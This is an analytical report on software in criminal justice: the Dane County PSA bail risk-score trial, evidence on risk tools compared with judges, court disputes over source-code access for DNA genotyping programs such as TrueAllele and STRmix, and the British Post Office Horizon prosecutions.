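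The solution is to calculate the result under the best and worst assumptions about the 89. Suppose that 120 of the 195 stayed out of trouble. Following the recommendation would have given all 120 an unnecessary cash bail. Even if all 89 cash bails were also unnecessary, the recommendation would have avoided only those 89, so it would have produced at least 31 more false positives than the commissioner did. The published method refines this logic by using both halves of the trial to narrow the range.

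The score alone produced more false positives than the commissioners did, whether or not they had the printout, and it did not produce significantly fewer false negatives. The excess of false positives was particularly clear for non-white people.

Whether that makes the score worse overall depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail (a false positive) is compared with a release that goes wrong (a false negative). When the outcome is a new arrest, the commissioners' decisions are clearly better than the score alone only if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. When the outcome is violent crime, it need only be 0.35 times as bad. Below these thresholds the comparison is inconclusive, and the score alone was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

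The score performed poorly in large part because it was harsher than the commissioners. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while they set it in 25%. The county's own framework helped determine when cash bail was recommended, and a more lenient framework would have produced fewer false positives and more false negatives from the same PSA scores. The experiment therefore tested the county's policy as well as the score's predictions. The commissioners also had information that the formula did not use, such as the circumstances of the arrest.

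The researchers ran the same comparison with Llama 3, a language model from 2024. They told it to act as a Dane County judge and gave it only the PSA's inputs. It too was harsher than the commissioners. Much stronger models now exist, but they would still lack the police affidavit and the lawyers' arguments unless someone supplied them.

### Why rearrests did not fall

A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants from January 2020. The county made this change without waiting for the final report on the full trial, which came four years later.

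*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that the printout moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new arrests, the printout reduced the use of signature bonds from 58% to 45% of cases, mostly replacing them with cash bail of $500 or less. Yet 28% of all people in the printout group had a new arrest before their case ended, against 27% in the group without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

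Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the PSA did not sort people well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only somewhat more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that holds for people with a score of 5, moving 13 in every 100 of them from signature bonds to cash bail would prevent less than one new arrest.

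The second explanation also shows a weakness in how researchers grade decisions. They count cash bail as correct when the person goes on to commit a crime, even though the bail did not prevent the crime. Even a perfect prediction could not have helped much if the commissioner had no effective way to act on it.

### Can risk scores predict?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that can be confused in a single trial: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A tool can predict well but no better than judges, or predict better than judges without improving their decisions.

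Researchers usually use the area under the curve, or AUC, to measure how well these tools predict rearrest. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested got a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1. In a 2021 review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, Desmarais and colleagues found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that if each rearrested person were paired with each person who was not, the tools would put 27% to 36% of the pairs in the wrong order, again counting ties as half.

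Sentencing tools vary more. A 2022 review by Fazel and colleagues covered nine of them and found values from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. Across all studies, values ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82.

These figures show that risk scores are informative, but an AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people, not how many people with a given score reoffend. Few studies report whether a tool's predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. Faults in arrest data also affect the AUC. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies of missed court dates more, because courts record those themselves and they depend less on where police patrol.

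Most of the tools in use also rely on an old technique, adding up a handful of weighted factors. The review found only one machine learning system in use for these decisions, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Machine learning may not help much here, because it does best with rich data such as images or text, and a criminal record contains only a few simple facts.

### Can they beat judges?

The best-known evidence that an algorithm can outperform judges is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City by Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a machine learning model on past cases and simulated its decisions. To deal with the selective labels problem, they relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges release many more people than others, so the behaviour of people released by lenient judges can indicate what similar people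 jailed by strict judges would have done.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulated algorithm could cut crime, which here mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. It could instead cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. They tended to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing risky people accused of minor offenses and jailing safer people accused of serious ones.

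These gains are much larger than anything in Dane County, but they come from a simulation in which no judge received advice. The algorithm was also more complex than the PSA. In a 2024 reanalysis of the same data, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing their decisions in the cases where they went wrong was a clear improvement, but replacing every human decision was not.

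Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to imitate the judges, and it outperformed them. This suggests that the judges had a sensible rule but applied it unevenly.

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a short decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and earlier warrants. For 17 of the magistrates, a tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85% of decisions.

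That figure is less impressive than it sounds. The magistrates refused to release people on a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so a rule of always refusing would also have matched most decisions. The researchers had also excluded between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases because no good tree could explain them.

The comparison between magistrates is stronger evidence. Decisions in two similar cases matched 76% of the time when the same magistrate heard both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates heard them. Facts missing from the database could explain some disagreement, but they would also make a single magistrate look inconsistent. The gap suggests that the outcome depended heavily on which magistrate heard the case.

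The cases that no decision tree could explain are a good reason to keep the magistrates. The researchers read the files for a sample of them, and every one involved something a formula would have missed: a recording error, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database did not contain.

A shared score might still make judges more consistent with each other. In Dane County, Greiner and colleagues found that bail types and amounts varied markedly less when commissioners had the printout. Greater consistency is a benefit in itself, but it does not make the decisions correct.

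### Do judges decide better with a score?

Outside Dane County, nearly all the evidence on real judges comes from observational studies, which compare decisions before and after a court adopts a tool or look for patterns in past cases. In a 2019 review of 22 such studies, Viljoen and colleagues found that risk tools were associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and slightly less reoffending (0.85). At an odds ratio of 0.63, a court that used to jail half of its defendants would jail about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A court that adopts a risk tool is often trying to reduce its jail population in other ways at the same time, and a before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate the causes.

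Virginia introduced a risk score in 2003 to help judges divert low-risk offenders from prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from the score's recommendations, and that it influenced them less over time. Judges were more lenient than recommended with some groups, depending on age, employment and marital status, and gave Black offenders longer sentences than recommended. In a simulation, following every recommendation led to shorter sentences, less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. This result is tentative because the simulation assumed that people in prison would, if released, have behaved like released people with the same score, an assumption that the selective labels problem undermines.

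*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), by Angelova and colleagues, examined which departures from the algorithm's advice help. It compared 62 bail judges who received cases at random and found that some did better than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this predicted little. Both groups used information beyond the score, but only the better judges used information that mattered. With so few judges, these findings are only suggestive.

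Laboratory studies with members of the public had similar results. In a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. Green and Chen found in the same year that advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm's.

### Rubber-stamping and unjustified overrides

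Supporters of risk scores fear that judges will overrule them for bad reasons, and the evidence supports this fear more than it supports critics' fear that judges will simply approve them. Commissioners in Dane County rejected the recommendation in almost a quarter of the cases where they had it, and Virginia's judges relied on their tool less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the research shows no sign of judges treating scores as a shortcut.

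This is reassuring about the average case, but it does not rule out automation bias, because nobody planted errors to see whether the commissioners would catch a faulty score. One way to test this would be to simulate hearings in which some printouts listed another person's convictions. Research in other fields suggests that the bias depends on workload, so a commissioner with more hearings might behave differently.

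An agreement rate also cannot show whether judges defer to a tool. In Dane County, commissioners who saw the printout agreed with the tool 75.5% of the time, and those without it agreed almost as often. Critics who saw only the first figure could have called it rubber-stamping. To find out, a court needs to record some of its judges' decisions before they see the tool's output.

Commissioners who had the printout overrode its recommendation 232 times, and 162 of those decisions were more lenient than the recommendation. Many of these were probably right, since the score alone would have caused more unnecessary cash bail. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that the printout made commissioners better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Forcing judges to follow the score would remove their good overrides along with the bad ones. A more promising approach would be to record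 the reason for each override and compare it with what happened later. A judge might then learn, for example, that an out-of-state address is a poor reason to jail someone.

### Face matches and generated text

The Dane County trial doesn't show how police will treat a face match or how judges will treat a draft from a language model. Someone who can easily do without a tool's advice is in a much better position to reject it. A commissioner in Dane County could form an opinion without the PSA, and both lawyers had the same printout and could argue against it. A detective with a blurred picture of a stranger may have no other idea who it shows, and no defence lawyer is there to object.

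Unlike a risk score, generated text supplies reasons as well as a conclusion. The PSA printout left the commissioner to explain the decision, whereas a draft ruling may contain a complete and persuasive explanation that includes a false citation. That mistake is easier to check than a prediction, which nobody can verify at a bail hearing, because a clerk can find out in a few minutes whether a case exists.

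## DNA software: source code and the right to test it

Probabilistic genotyping programs interpret samples that contain too little DNA, or DNA from too many people, for an analyst to separate. Nobody can check their output by hand. The best known are TrueAllele, made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, developed by forensic institutes in New Zealand and South Australia. STRmix is now used by 99 American laboratories, according to the press release *North Louisiana Crime Lab Joins 98 Other U.S. Forensic Labs* (EIN Presswire, 2026). Defendants may challenge these programs in court, but American judges disagree about whether defendants may also inspect the source code.

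### From a mixed sample to a likelihood ratio

A laboratory first copies the DNA at certain places on the chromosomes, called loci, where a short sequence repeats a different number of times in different people. Everyone has two versions, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent. A machine sorts the copied fragments by length and charts each allele as a peak. The peak's position gives the number of repeats, and its height indicates how much of that DNA was present.

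One person's DNA produces at most two peaks at a locus. Suppose a swab from a gun shows tall peaks at 12 and 14 repeats and short ones at 13 and 17. Someone with alleles 12 and 14 probably left most of the DNA, and someone with 13 and 17 may have left the rest. But copying the DNA creates "stutter", small false peaks next to real ones, so the peak at 13 could be a by-product of the one at 14. An allele can also fail to show up because there was too little of it (drop-out), and a stray fragment from contamination can add a peak (drop-in).

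Analysts traditionally dealt with this by ignoring every peak below a set height. In one murder case, this left the New York State Police laboratory with 4 usable loci out of 15, as Chief Judge DiFiore recounted in *People v Wakefield* (2022). The newer programs use the small peaks as well, and work by guided trial and error:

1. The analyst enters the chart data and an assumption about how many people contributed.
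2. The program proposes a full explanation, with a DNA profile for each contributor and the share of the DNA that each one left.
3. It calculates what peaks this explanation would produce, allowing for stutter, drop-out and drop-in, and compares them with the real ones.
4. It changes the proposal slightly and tries again, many thousands of times, favouring explanations that fit better.
5. The more often it returns to a particular profile, the higher the probability it gives that profile.

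The program then compares these results with the suspect's profile. Suppose it gives an 80% probability that the second person on the gun has alleles 13 and 17, a pair found in 4% of the population. If the suspect has this pair, the likelihood ratio at that locus is 0.80 ÷ 0.04 = 20, meaning the evidence is 20 times more probable if the suspect contributed to it than if an unrelated person did. The program multiplies the ratios from all the loci, so five loci like this one would give 3.2 million. A locus where the suspect fits badly has a ratio below 1 and lowers the total.

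### What a ratio of one million means

A likelihood ratio is not the probability that the suspect left the DNA. To get that probability, one also needs the prior odds, meaning the odds based on everything else in the case. Suppose a million other people could have left the DNA and no other evidence points to the suspect. The prior odds are then one to a million, and a likelihood ratio of one million raises them to:

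1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1

These are even odds, a 50% chance. Among a million other people, we would expect about one to fit the sample as well as the suspect does. If other evidence had already narrowed the possible sources to the suspect and ten others, the same ratio would give odds of 100,000 to 1.

Judges also misinterpret the likelihood ratio, which compares how well two explanations account for the DNA. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division wrote that the ratio "effectively compares the probability of his guilt against a presumption of innocence". The ratio does not measure the probability of guilt, and even someone who certainly left DNA may be innocent. Wakefield, for example, did not dispute that he had been in the victim's home, and his expert thought his DNA might have reached the victim's body indirectly.

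### State v. Pickett: access under a protective order

In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and another man within a few blocks, and police found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's escape route. Traditional analysis showed that Pickett was the main contributor to two DNA samples from the mask. The samples from the guns were too poor for that method, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software linked Pickett to the revolver.

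New Jersey courts had not used TrueAllele before. Under the *Frye* test, which the state then applied in criminal cases, prosecutors had to show that scientists in the relevant field generally accepted the method. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code, the outside software it depended on, and records of its design, testing and bugs. Its expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, wanted to run the code as well as read it.

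Cybergenetics considered the code a trade secret, as Northpointe did with COMPAS, but offered to let an expert inspect it on strict terms. The expert would read it on a company computer under video surveillance, take notes only by hand, and automatically owe $1 million for any breach. The company later dropped some conditions, including a requirement to hand over the notes, but it kept the handwriting rule and the $1 million liability. Perlin estimated that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. The trial judge sided with the prosecution.

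The Appellate Division reversed. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need is entitled to the code and its supporting records under a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and what they may do with it. A judge considering a request for access should weigh whether it has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court could protect the company's property, and anything unusual about the case. Pickett met this standard, largely because Adams had explained in detail what he needed and why.

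The court's main reason was that a program can implement a sound method incorrectly. TrueAllele had 36 validation studies, but only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh, and none of the 36 had examined the code. Eighteen courts had refused to order access, but the New Jersey judges gave these rulings little weight. The earliest, from 2012, relied on two studies that Perlin had co-written, and later courts had followed it with little further examination.

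On trade secrets, the court pointed out that companies suing each other over software often exchange source code under protective orders. A model order for patent cases in northern California lets experts print parts of the code and imposes no automatic fine, though anyone who leaks the material can be punished for contempt of court. This is a strong answer to the secrecy argument, since it is hard to see why a murder defendant should get less access than a business rival.

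Less than two weeks later, prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information (Cybergenetics, *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration*, 2021). A later New Jersey murder case shows how access can work. The parties agreed on a protective order, and defence experts examined STRmix's code for three days in November 2022 (Lemieux, *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, 2025). They reviewed a newer version in May 2024, by which time New Jersey had replaced *Frye* with a test closer to the federal one.

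After twelve days of testimony and argument, Judge Lemieux admitted the STRmix evidence. The State argued that the code reviews had found no bugs. The judge observed that the defence's computer scientists had called a comprehensive review essential but had not completed one. Access to the code did not keep the evidence out, and it gave prosecutors an argument in the program's favour. Three years passed between the first defence motion and the ruling, but the first code review took three days. Much of the delay came from late expert reports and the change in the law.

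### What independent checks have found

The best evidence for code review comes from the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program that New York City's medical examiner developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered the code disclosed, Adams examined it and found a function that users had not known about and the published studies had not described. The function silently dropped some loci from the calculation when certain allele frequencies added up to more than 0.97.

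Dropping a locus can change the result greatly. Suppose a suspect has a ratio of 20 at each of four loci but only 0.1 at a fifth, where the profile fits badly. The ratios multiply to 16,000, but if the program drops the fifth locus, the total rises to 160,000. Dropping a locus that fitted well would lower the total, but two software experts told the *Pickett* court that the function tended to overstate guilt. The city later stopped using FST. In 2020, New York's highest court held that a trial judge should not have admitted FST results without a hearing on whether scientists accepted the program. *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022) discusses the ruling.

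STRmix's history shows that errors can survive validation and years of use, but it is weaker evidence than FST's that reading the code is the way to find them. In 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed a coding error that had been in the program since 2012. The *Pickett* court wrote that independent analysts had reviewed the code and found false results in 60 cases. The software experts had told the court that 60 cases were affected and that 24 of them needed new likelihood ratios. But a footnote in the ruling quotes a newspaper report that the old and new ratios appeared to be the same, and elsewhere the court accepts that testing had revealed STRmix's errors first. In a reply to the ruling, STRmix (2021) denied that code review had found any of its coding errors or that any had affected a criminal trial. Adams said that his own review in 2015 had identified potential problems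 that he could not have discovered any other way.

A simpler check is to run the same data through a second program. New York prosecutors accused Oral Hillary of murdering a boy, and two programs analyzed DNA from under the boy's fingernails. TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result, but STRmix produced a ratio that supported the prosecution. In 2016, the judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not done its own validation of the program, and later acquitted Hillary.

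In a recent federal case about a gun, *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Cybergenetics ran the data through five unaffiliated programs and got ratios similar to TrueAllele's (Bove, 2026). This agreement makes a serious coding error in TrueAllele much less likely to explain the result. It would not reveal a contaminated sample or a wrong assumption entered into all six programs, such as the wrong number of contributors.

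### Courts that did not require the code

A year after *Pickett*, New York's highest court reached the opposite result in *Wakefield*. John Wakefield was accused of strangling a man with a guitar amplifier cord. The police laboratory calculated that about 1 in 1,088 unrelated people could have contributed to a stain on the back of the victim's collar. TrueAllele, which also used the small peaks, gave a likelihood ratio of 170 quintillion (170 followed by 18 zeros) for the same stain.

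All seven judges upheld the conviction, but they split four to three on the software. The majority held that scientists generally accepted TrueAllele's method and that the defence did not need the code to contest that acceptance. DiFiore relied on about 25 validation studies, approval by the state's forensic science commission, and use of the program by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Perlin had taken part in most of the studies, but the police laboratory had also tested the program.

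Judge Rivera, writing for the other three, thought the trial judge should have excluded the TrueAllele results, although the remaining evidence was strong enough to convict. She compared publishing the formulas without the code to pointing to the right equation on a test and giving an answer without showing the work. Her comparison may be too harsh, because laboratories can test the answers on samples whose contributors they know. But she noted that only one of the published studies identified the version of TrueAllele it had tested, and that Cybergenetics had not kept old versions. This gap is serious because a study of one version may miss a mistake introduced in the next.

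The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Wakefield's lawyers called no expert at the hearing and never filed a motion showing a particular need for the code, while Pickett's lawyers had a 24-page statement from Adams. The New York majority also applied disclosure rules that the state has since replaced. Rivera noted that the court had left open whether a future defendant could get the code under a protective order.

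Under the *Daubert* test, federal judges consider whether a method can be tested, how often it errs, what standards govern it, whether it has passed peer review and whether scientists accept it. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the DNA software STRmix met this test. The court reasoned that laboratories can mix DNA from known people and count how often the program wrongly includes or excludes someone.

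The Third Circuit followed *Gissantaner* in March 2026. Police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's ID, and TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion for his DNA on it. The defence had received the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university laboratory, and a chance to run the program. Judge Bove concluded that this was enough to test TrueAllele and that *Daubert* did not entitle the defence to the source code. He left fairness concerns mainly to the rules on disclosure. Those rules generally cover only what the prosecution team holds, but the code belongs to a private company.

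Courts have increasingly accepted the software. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts nine appellate rulings on TrueAllele's reliability, all in its favour, including one from Louisiana's Supreme Court. (*Pickett* concerned access to the code, not whether the results were admissible.) These rulings are useful evidence of what a court is likely to do, but not of how often the program errs, because many of them rely on the same studies.

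### Can a defendant confront software?

Wakefield also argued that the source code was the real witness against him and that the Sixth Amendment therefore gave him a right to confront it. The majority agreed that TrueAllele's report was testimonial, because Cybergenetics had prepared it for the prosecution. But it held that code is not a witness, since nobody can cross-examine it. Perlin and the analyst who produced the underlying DNA data had both testified, and the court considered that sufficient.

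Courts can be much stricter about human analysts than about software. Accurso's *New York Court of Appeals Reverses Conviction* reports that the same New York court overturned a robbery conviction because prosecutors had not shown that the testifying analyst was sufficiently involved in producing the DNA profile. A Massachusetts appeals court also threw out a 2023 manslaughter conviction that relied on testimony from substitute DNA analysts, according to Law360's *Manslaughter Verdict Vacated Over DNA Analysts' Testimony*. A defendant may therefore be able to question the person who ran the test without being able to examine the code that interpreted the results.

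*Wakefield* was an unusually easy case for cross-examination because the witness had designed the program. Most laboratories that use such software would send an analyst who did not write it, and even at Wakefield's hearing, the defence established that some analysts did not fully understand the mathematics. An analyst can explain why they assumed three contributors instead of four, but perhaps not how the program chose between two explanations of a small peak. For questions about the program's choices, access to the program and its records would help more than further questioning of the analyst. In 2022, Wakefield's lawyer asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether the Confrontation Clause requires disclosure of the code (Hug's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*), but the Court has not ruled on it.

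### Testing the program or reading its code

Vendors mainly reply that validation studies test a program better than reading its code does. Perlin testified that the question was whether the software gave reliable results, not what its text looked like. The guidelines of the FBI-backed working group on DNA methods also call for testing, not code review. In a 2014 study by Perlin and Virginia's forensic laboratory, TrueAllele had a false positive rate of 0.005%. Perlin estimated the rate for manual comparison at 2% to 6%.

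The *Pickett* court objected that such tests cannot prove a likelihood ratio correct. A likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, unlike a breathalyser reading, which can be compared with a blood test. That is right for a single ratio, but researchers can still check a large set of them without the source code. If a program's ratios are sound, people who did not contribute to a sample should get a ratio of 10,000 or more at most about once in 10,000 comparisons. In a million such comparisons, 100 ratios that high would be acceptable, but 1,000 would show that the program exaggerates.

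The method cannot directly check the enormous ratios reported in court. In *Anderson*, Perlin estimated the chance of error at about one in 146 trillion. No laboratory could run enough comparisons to observe such a rate, so the figure depends on the program's model being right. The figure also doesn't cover a swapped label or a contaminated swab, which are far more likely.

Testing can also miss errors that occur only under particular conditions. FST's hidden function applied only when the frequencies passed a cutoff, and someone may have added it after the validation study. A person reading the code could see the cutoff and test samples on both sides of it. Reading the code would often not be enough either, because a strange line may have no effect on the results. It is sensible to read the code for conditions that might cause trouble, then run the program to see whether they do.

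Vendors now offer the defence more access to their software and source code than they once did. Cybergenetics offers executable software and confidential access to the code, according to its *TrueAllele Reliability Upheld in Over 50 Admissibility Challenges* (2026). In its *US v. Anderson* (2024), the company complained that Anderson's lawyers had argued about source code but refused to test the program it had given them. This criticism is fair, but software is of little use to a defendant who cannot pay an expert to run it.

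Whoever tests the software should use samples like the one in the case. In *Gissantaner*, the sample came from three people, and only 7% of the DNA supposedly came from the defendant. The trial judge excluded the result, relying on a 2016 report by the President's science advisers. Grits for Breakfast (2019) explained that she read the report as supporting STRmix for three-person mixtures only when the person in question had contributed at least 20% of the DNA. The Sixth Circuit was right that the program could be tested, but good results with a 20% contributor would not by themselves show that it works with a 7% contributor.

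NIST reviewed the scientific basis for these methods and concluded in a 2021 draft that laboratories had published too little data for outsiders to judge the methods' reliability. NIST's 2024 report discusses the "factor space" of a validation study, meaning the combinations of conditions it covers, such as the number of contributors and how much DNA each one left. In a 2025 Maryland case described in slides by Cybergenetics, the defence argued that the laboratory had never tested a three-person mixture in the proportions 10:1:1, like the one from the victim's fingernails, but the judge admitted the result.

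That ruling may well have been reasonable. The contributor had left about 240 picograms of DNA, and in New York's validation studies TrueAllele gave accurate and repeatable results with as little as 15.6 picograms. But results in those studies also varied more with complex mixtures, so the amount of DNA alone does not show whether the program was reliable in this case. The laboratory could test this by mixing DNA from three known people in the same 10:1:1 proportions and checking the ratios the program reports, which would be much quicker than reading 170,000 lines of code.

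## Horizon and Cybercheck: prosecutions that relied on unverified software

The companies behind TrueAllele and STRmix can cite dozens of validation studies, but prosecutors have also relied on software that no independent expert had verified. Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, was not AI, but courts convicted hundreds of people on its figures before anyone outside the Post Office and its supplier could examine its faults. Cybercheck is a newer product, sold to American police as an automated way to place a suspect's phone at a crime scene.

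### How Horizon produced false shortfalls

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices under contract, often alongside a village shop. From 1999 the Post Office equipped their branches with Horizon, a computer system maintained by Fujitsu. It recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much money the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and entered the total. If the total was lower than Horizon's figure, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference, known as a shortfall.

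In 2015, staff at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, were recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not move on, so they pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts then showed £24,000 that had never existed. An auditor counting the cash would have found £8,000 and confirmed the shortfall. Such an audit is not an independent check on the shortfall, because it tests only the cash and the mistake was in Horizon's figure.

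Some faults were invisible to the branch. A bug discovered in 2010 could make the books balance on the subpostmaster's screen while the Post Office's central records showed a discrepancy. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office denied for years.

The Post Office's standard defence was that Horizon was robust, since it handled millions of transactions and most branches had no complaint. Even if Horizon handled most transactions correctly, this argument was weak. If 12,000 branches balanced their books every month on a system that got 9,999 of every 10,000 balances right, the system would still produce about 14 false shortfalls a year, or more than 200 in 15 years. Investigators go to the branches with shortfalls, so the system's rare failures end up in their caseload.

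### The prosecutions and what the Post Office withheld

In England and Wales, the Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, so it was the alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor at once. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* counts more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) gives a higher figure, over 900 from 1999 to 2015, because other authorities also prosecuted subpostmasters.

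Jo Hamilton ran a shop and post office in a Hampshire village. When she called the Post Office's helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000 and followed its instructions, the shortfall doubled. The Post Office later charged her with stealing £36,000, although its investigator had found no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop the theft charge.

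Many others faced the same charge. From 2005, a subpostmaster could not dispute a shortfall within Horizon and had to pay it or accept it as a debt before starting the next accounting period. Some signed accounts that they knew did not match the cash. Prosecutors could then charge them with signing false accounts, even when they could not show that any money was missing.

Seema Misra fought her case before a jury in 2010. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for Fujitsu's data and records of errors but received only part of them. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed the bug that made the books appear to balance. Their notes warned that it could affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. The defence never saw the notes. The jury convicted Misra, and she went to prison while pregnant.

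In July 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence in its prosecutions had failed to mention bugs he knew about, and that the Post Office had breached its duty to disclose. The convicted subpostmasters did not see this advice for seven years.

### The presumption that a computer works

Until 2000, the law would have required the Post Office to offer some proof that Horizon worked. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, reproduced in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a computer-produced document could prove a fact only if two conditions held. There had to be no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the document inaccurate, and the computer had to have been operating properly or, if it was not, the fault must not have affected the document.

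In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section, which it thought served "no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. The Post Office had supported repeal in its response to the Commission's consultation. According to Solicitors Journal, the barrister Paul Marshall thinks the Commission falsely assumed that most computer errors are obvious to the operator and that most result from what the operator enters. The 2010 bug was not obvious to the operator, and the second assumption cast suspicion on the subpostmaster.

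Since the repeal took effect, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the Ministry of Justice, if a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the evidence must then prove that it worked. This threshold was hard for subpostmasters to meet, even though it sounds low. They could say only that the money had never been missing. To show that a particular fault might have caused the shortfall, they needed Fujitsu's audit logs and error records, and the Post Office controlled access to them.

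The presumption's role in the convictions is less clear than its critics suggest. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. In the press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice blamed deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and said that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court.

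Section 69 might not have protected many defendants. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's testimony that the shop's tills were working. The ruling meant prosecutors did not need a computer expert, so a Fujitsu employee could probably have given the same assurance about Horizon.

Still, a presumption can influence a case without anyone mentioning it. A defence lawyer who expects the court to trust the computer has a reason to recommend a guilty plea, and a prosecutor who does not have to prove that the system works has little reason to ask for its error log. The presumption made it easier to withhold evidence, which probably did more damage than the presumption itself.

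### Bates, Hamilton and the 2024 Act

Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, and more than 500 others sued the Post Office in the High Court with money from a litigation funder. Civil disclosure gave their lawyers and computer expert documents that individual defendants had lacked, including Fujitsu's log of known errors and its engineers' fault reports. The Post Office spent over £100 million on the litigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

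In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. He concluded that the original version, in use until 2010, was not remotely robust, and that its replacement was better but still had significant faults. He also found that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely. He wrote that the Post Office's denials were "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat." The parties had settled days earlier for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs.

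A civil judgment could not undo a criminal conviction, so the subpostmasters also had to appeal. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it, including Jo Hamilton's. It held that fair trials had not been possible in those 39 cases because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose its problems. The court added that the Post Office had treated a shortfall in an unreliable system as a proven loss and had effectively left defendants to prove that no loss had occurred. It upheld the other three convictions, finding that Horizon's figures had not been essential to those prosecutions.

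The Post Office conceded that all 39 trials had been unfair. In 35 of the cases, it contested a second ground, that bringing the prosecutions at all had been an affront to justice, and the court ruled against it. The second ground matters because a trial can be unfair through an oversight, but in upholding this ground the court condemned the prosecutor's conduct.

Hundreds of convicted people had still not appealed, and some no longer trusted any court. Parliament therefore passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed the remaining eligible convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 May 2024. Scotland passed its own law. Nobody had to prove which bug had caused which shortfall. But this meant Parliament overruled the courts in cases it had not examined, and it probably cleared a few people who had stolen money. Ministers accepted that risk because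 a case-by-case review would have left many innocent people waiting, and some had already died.

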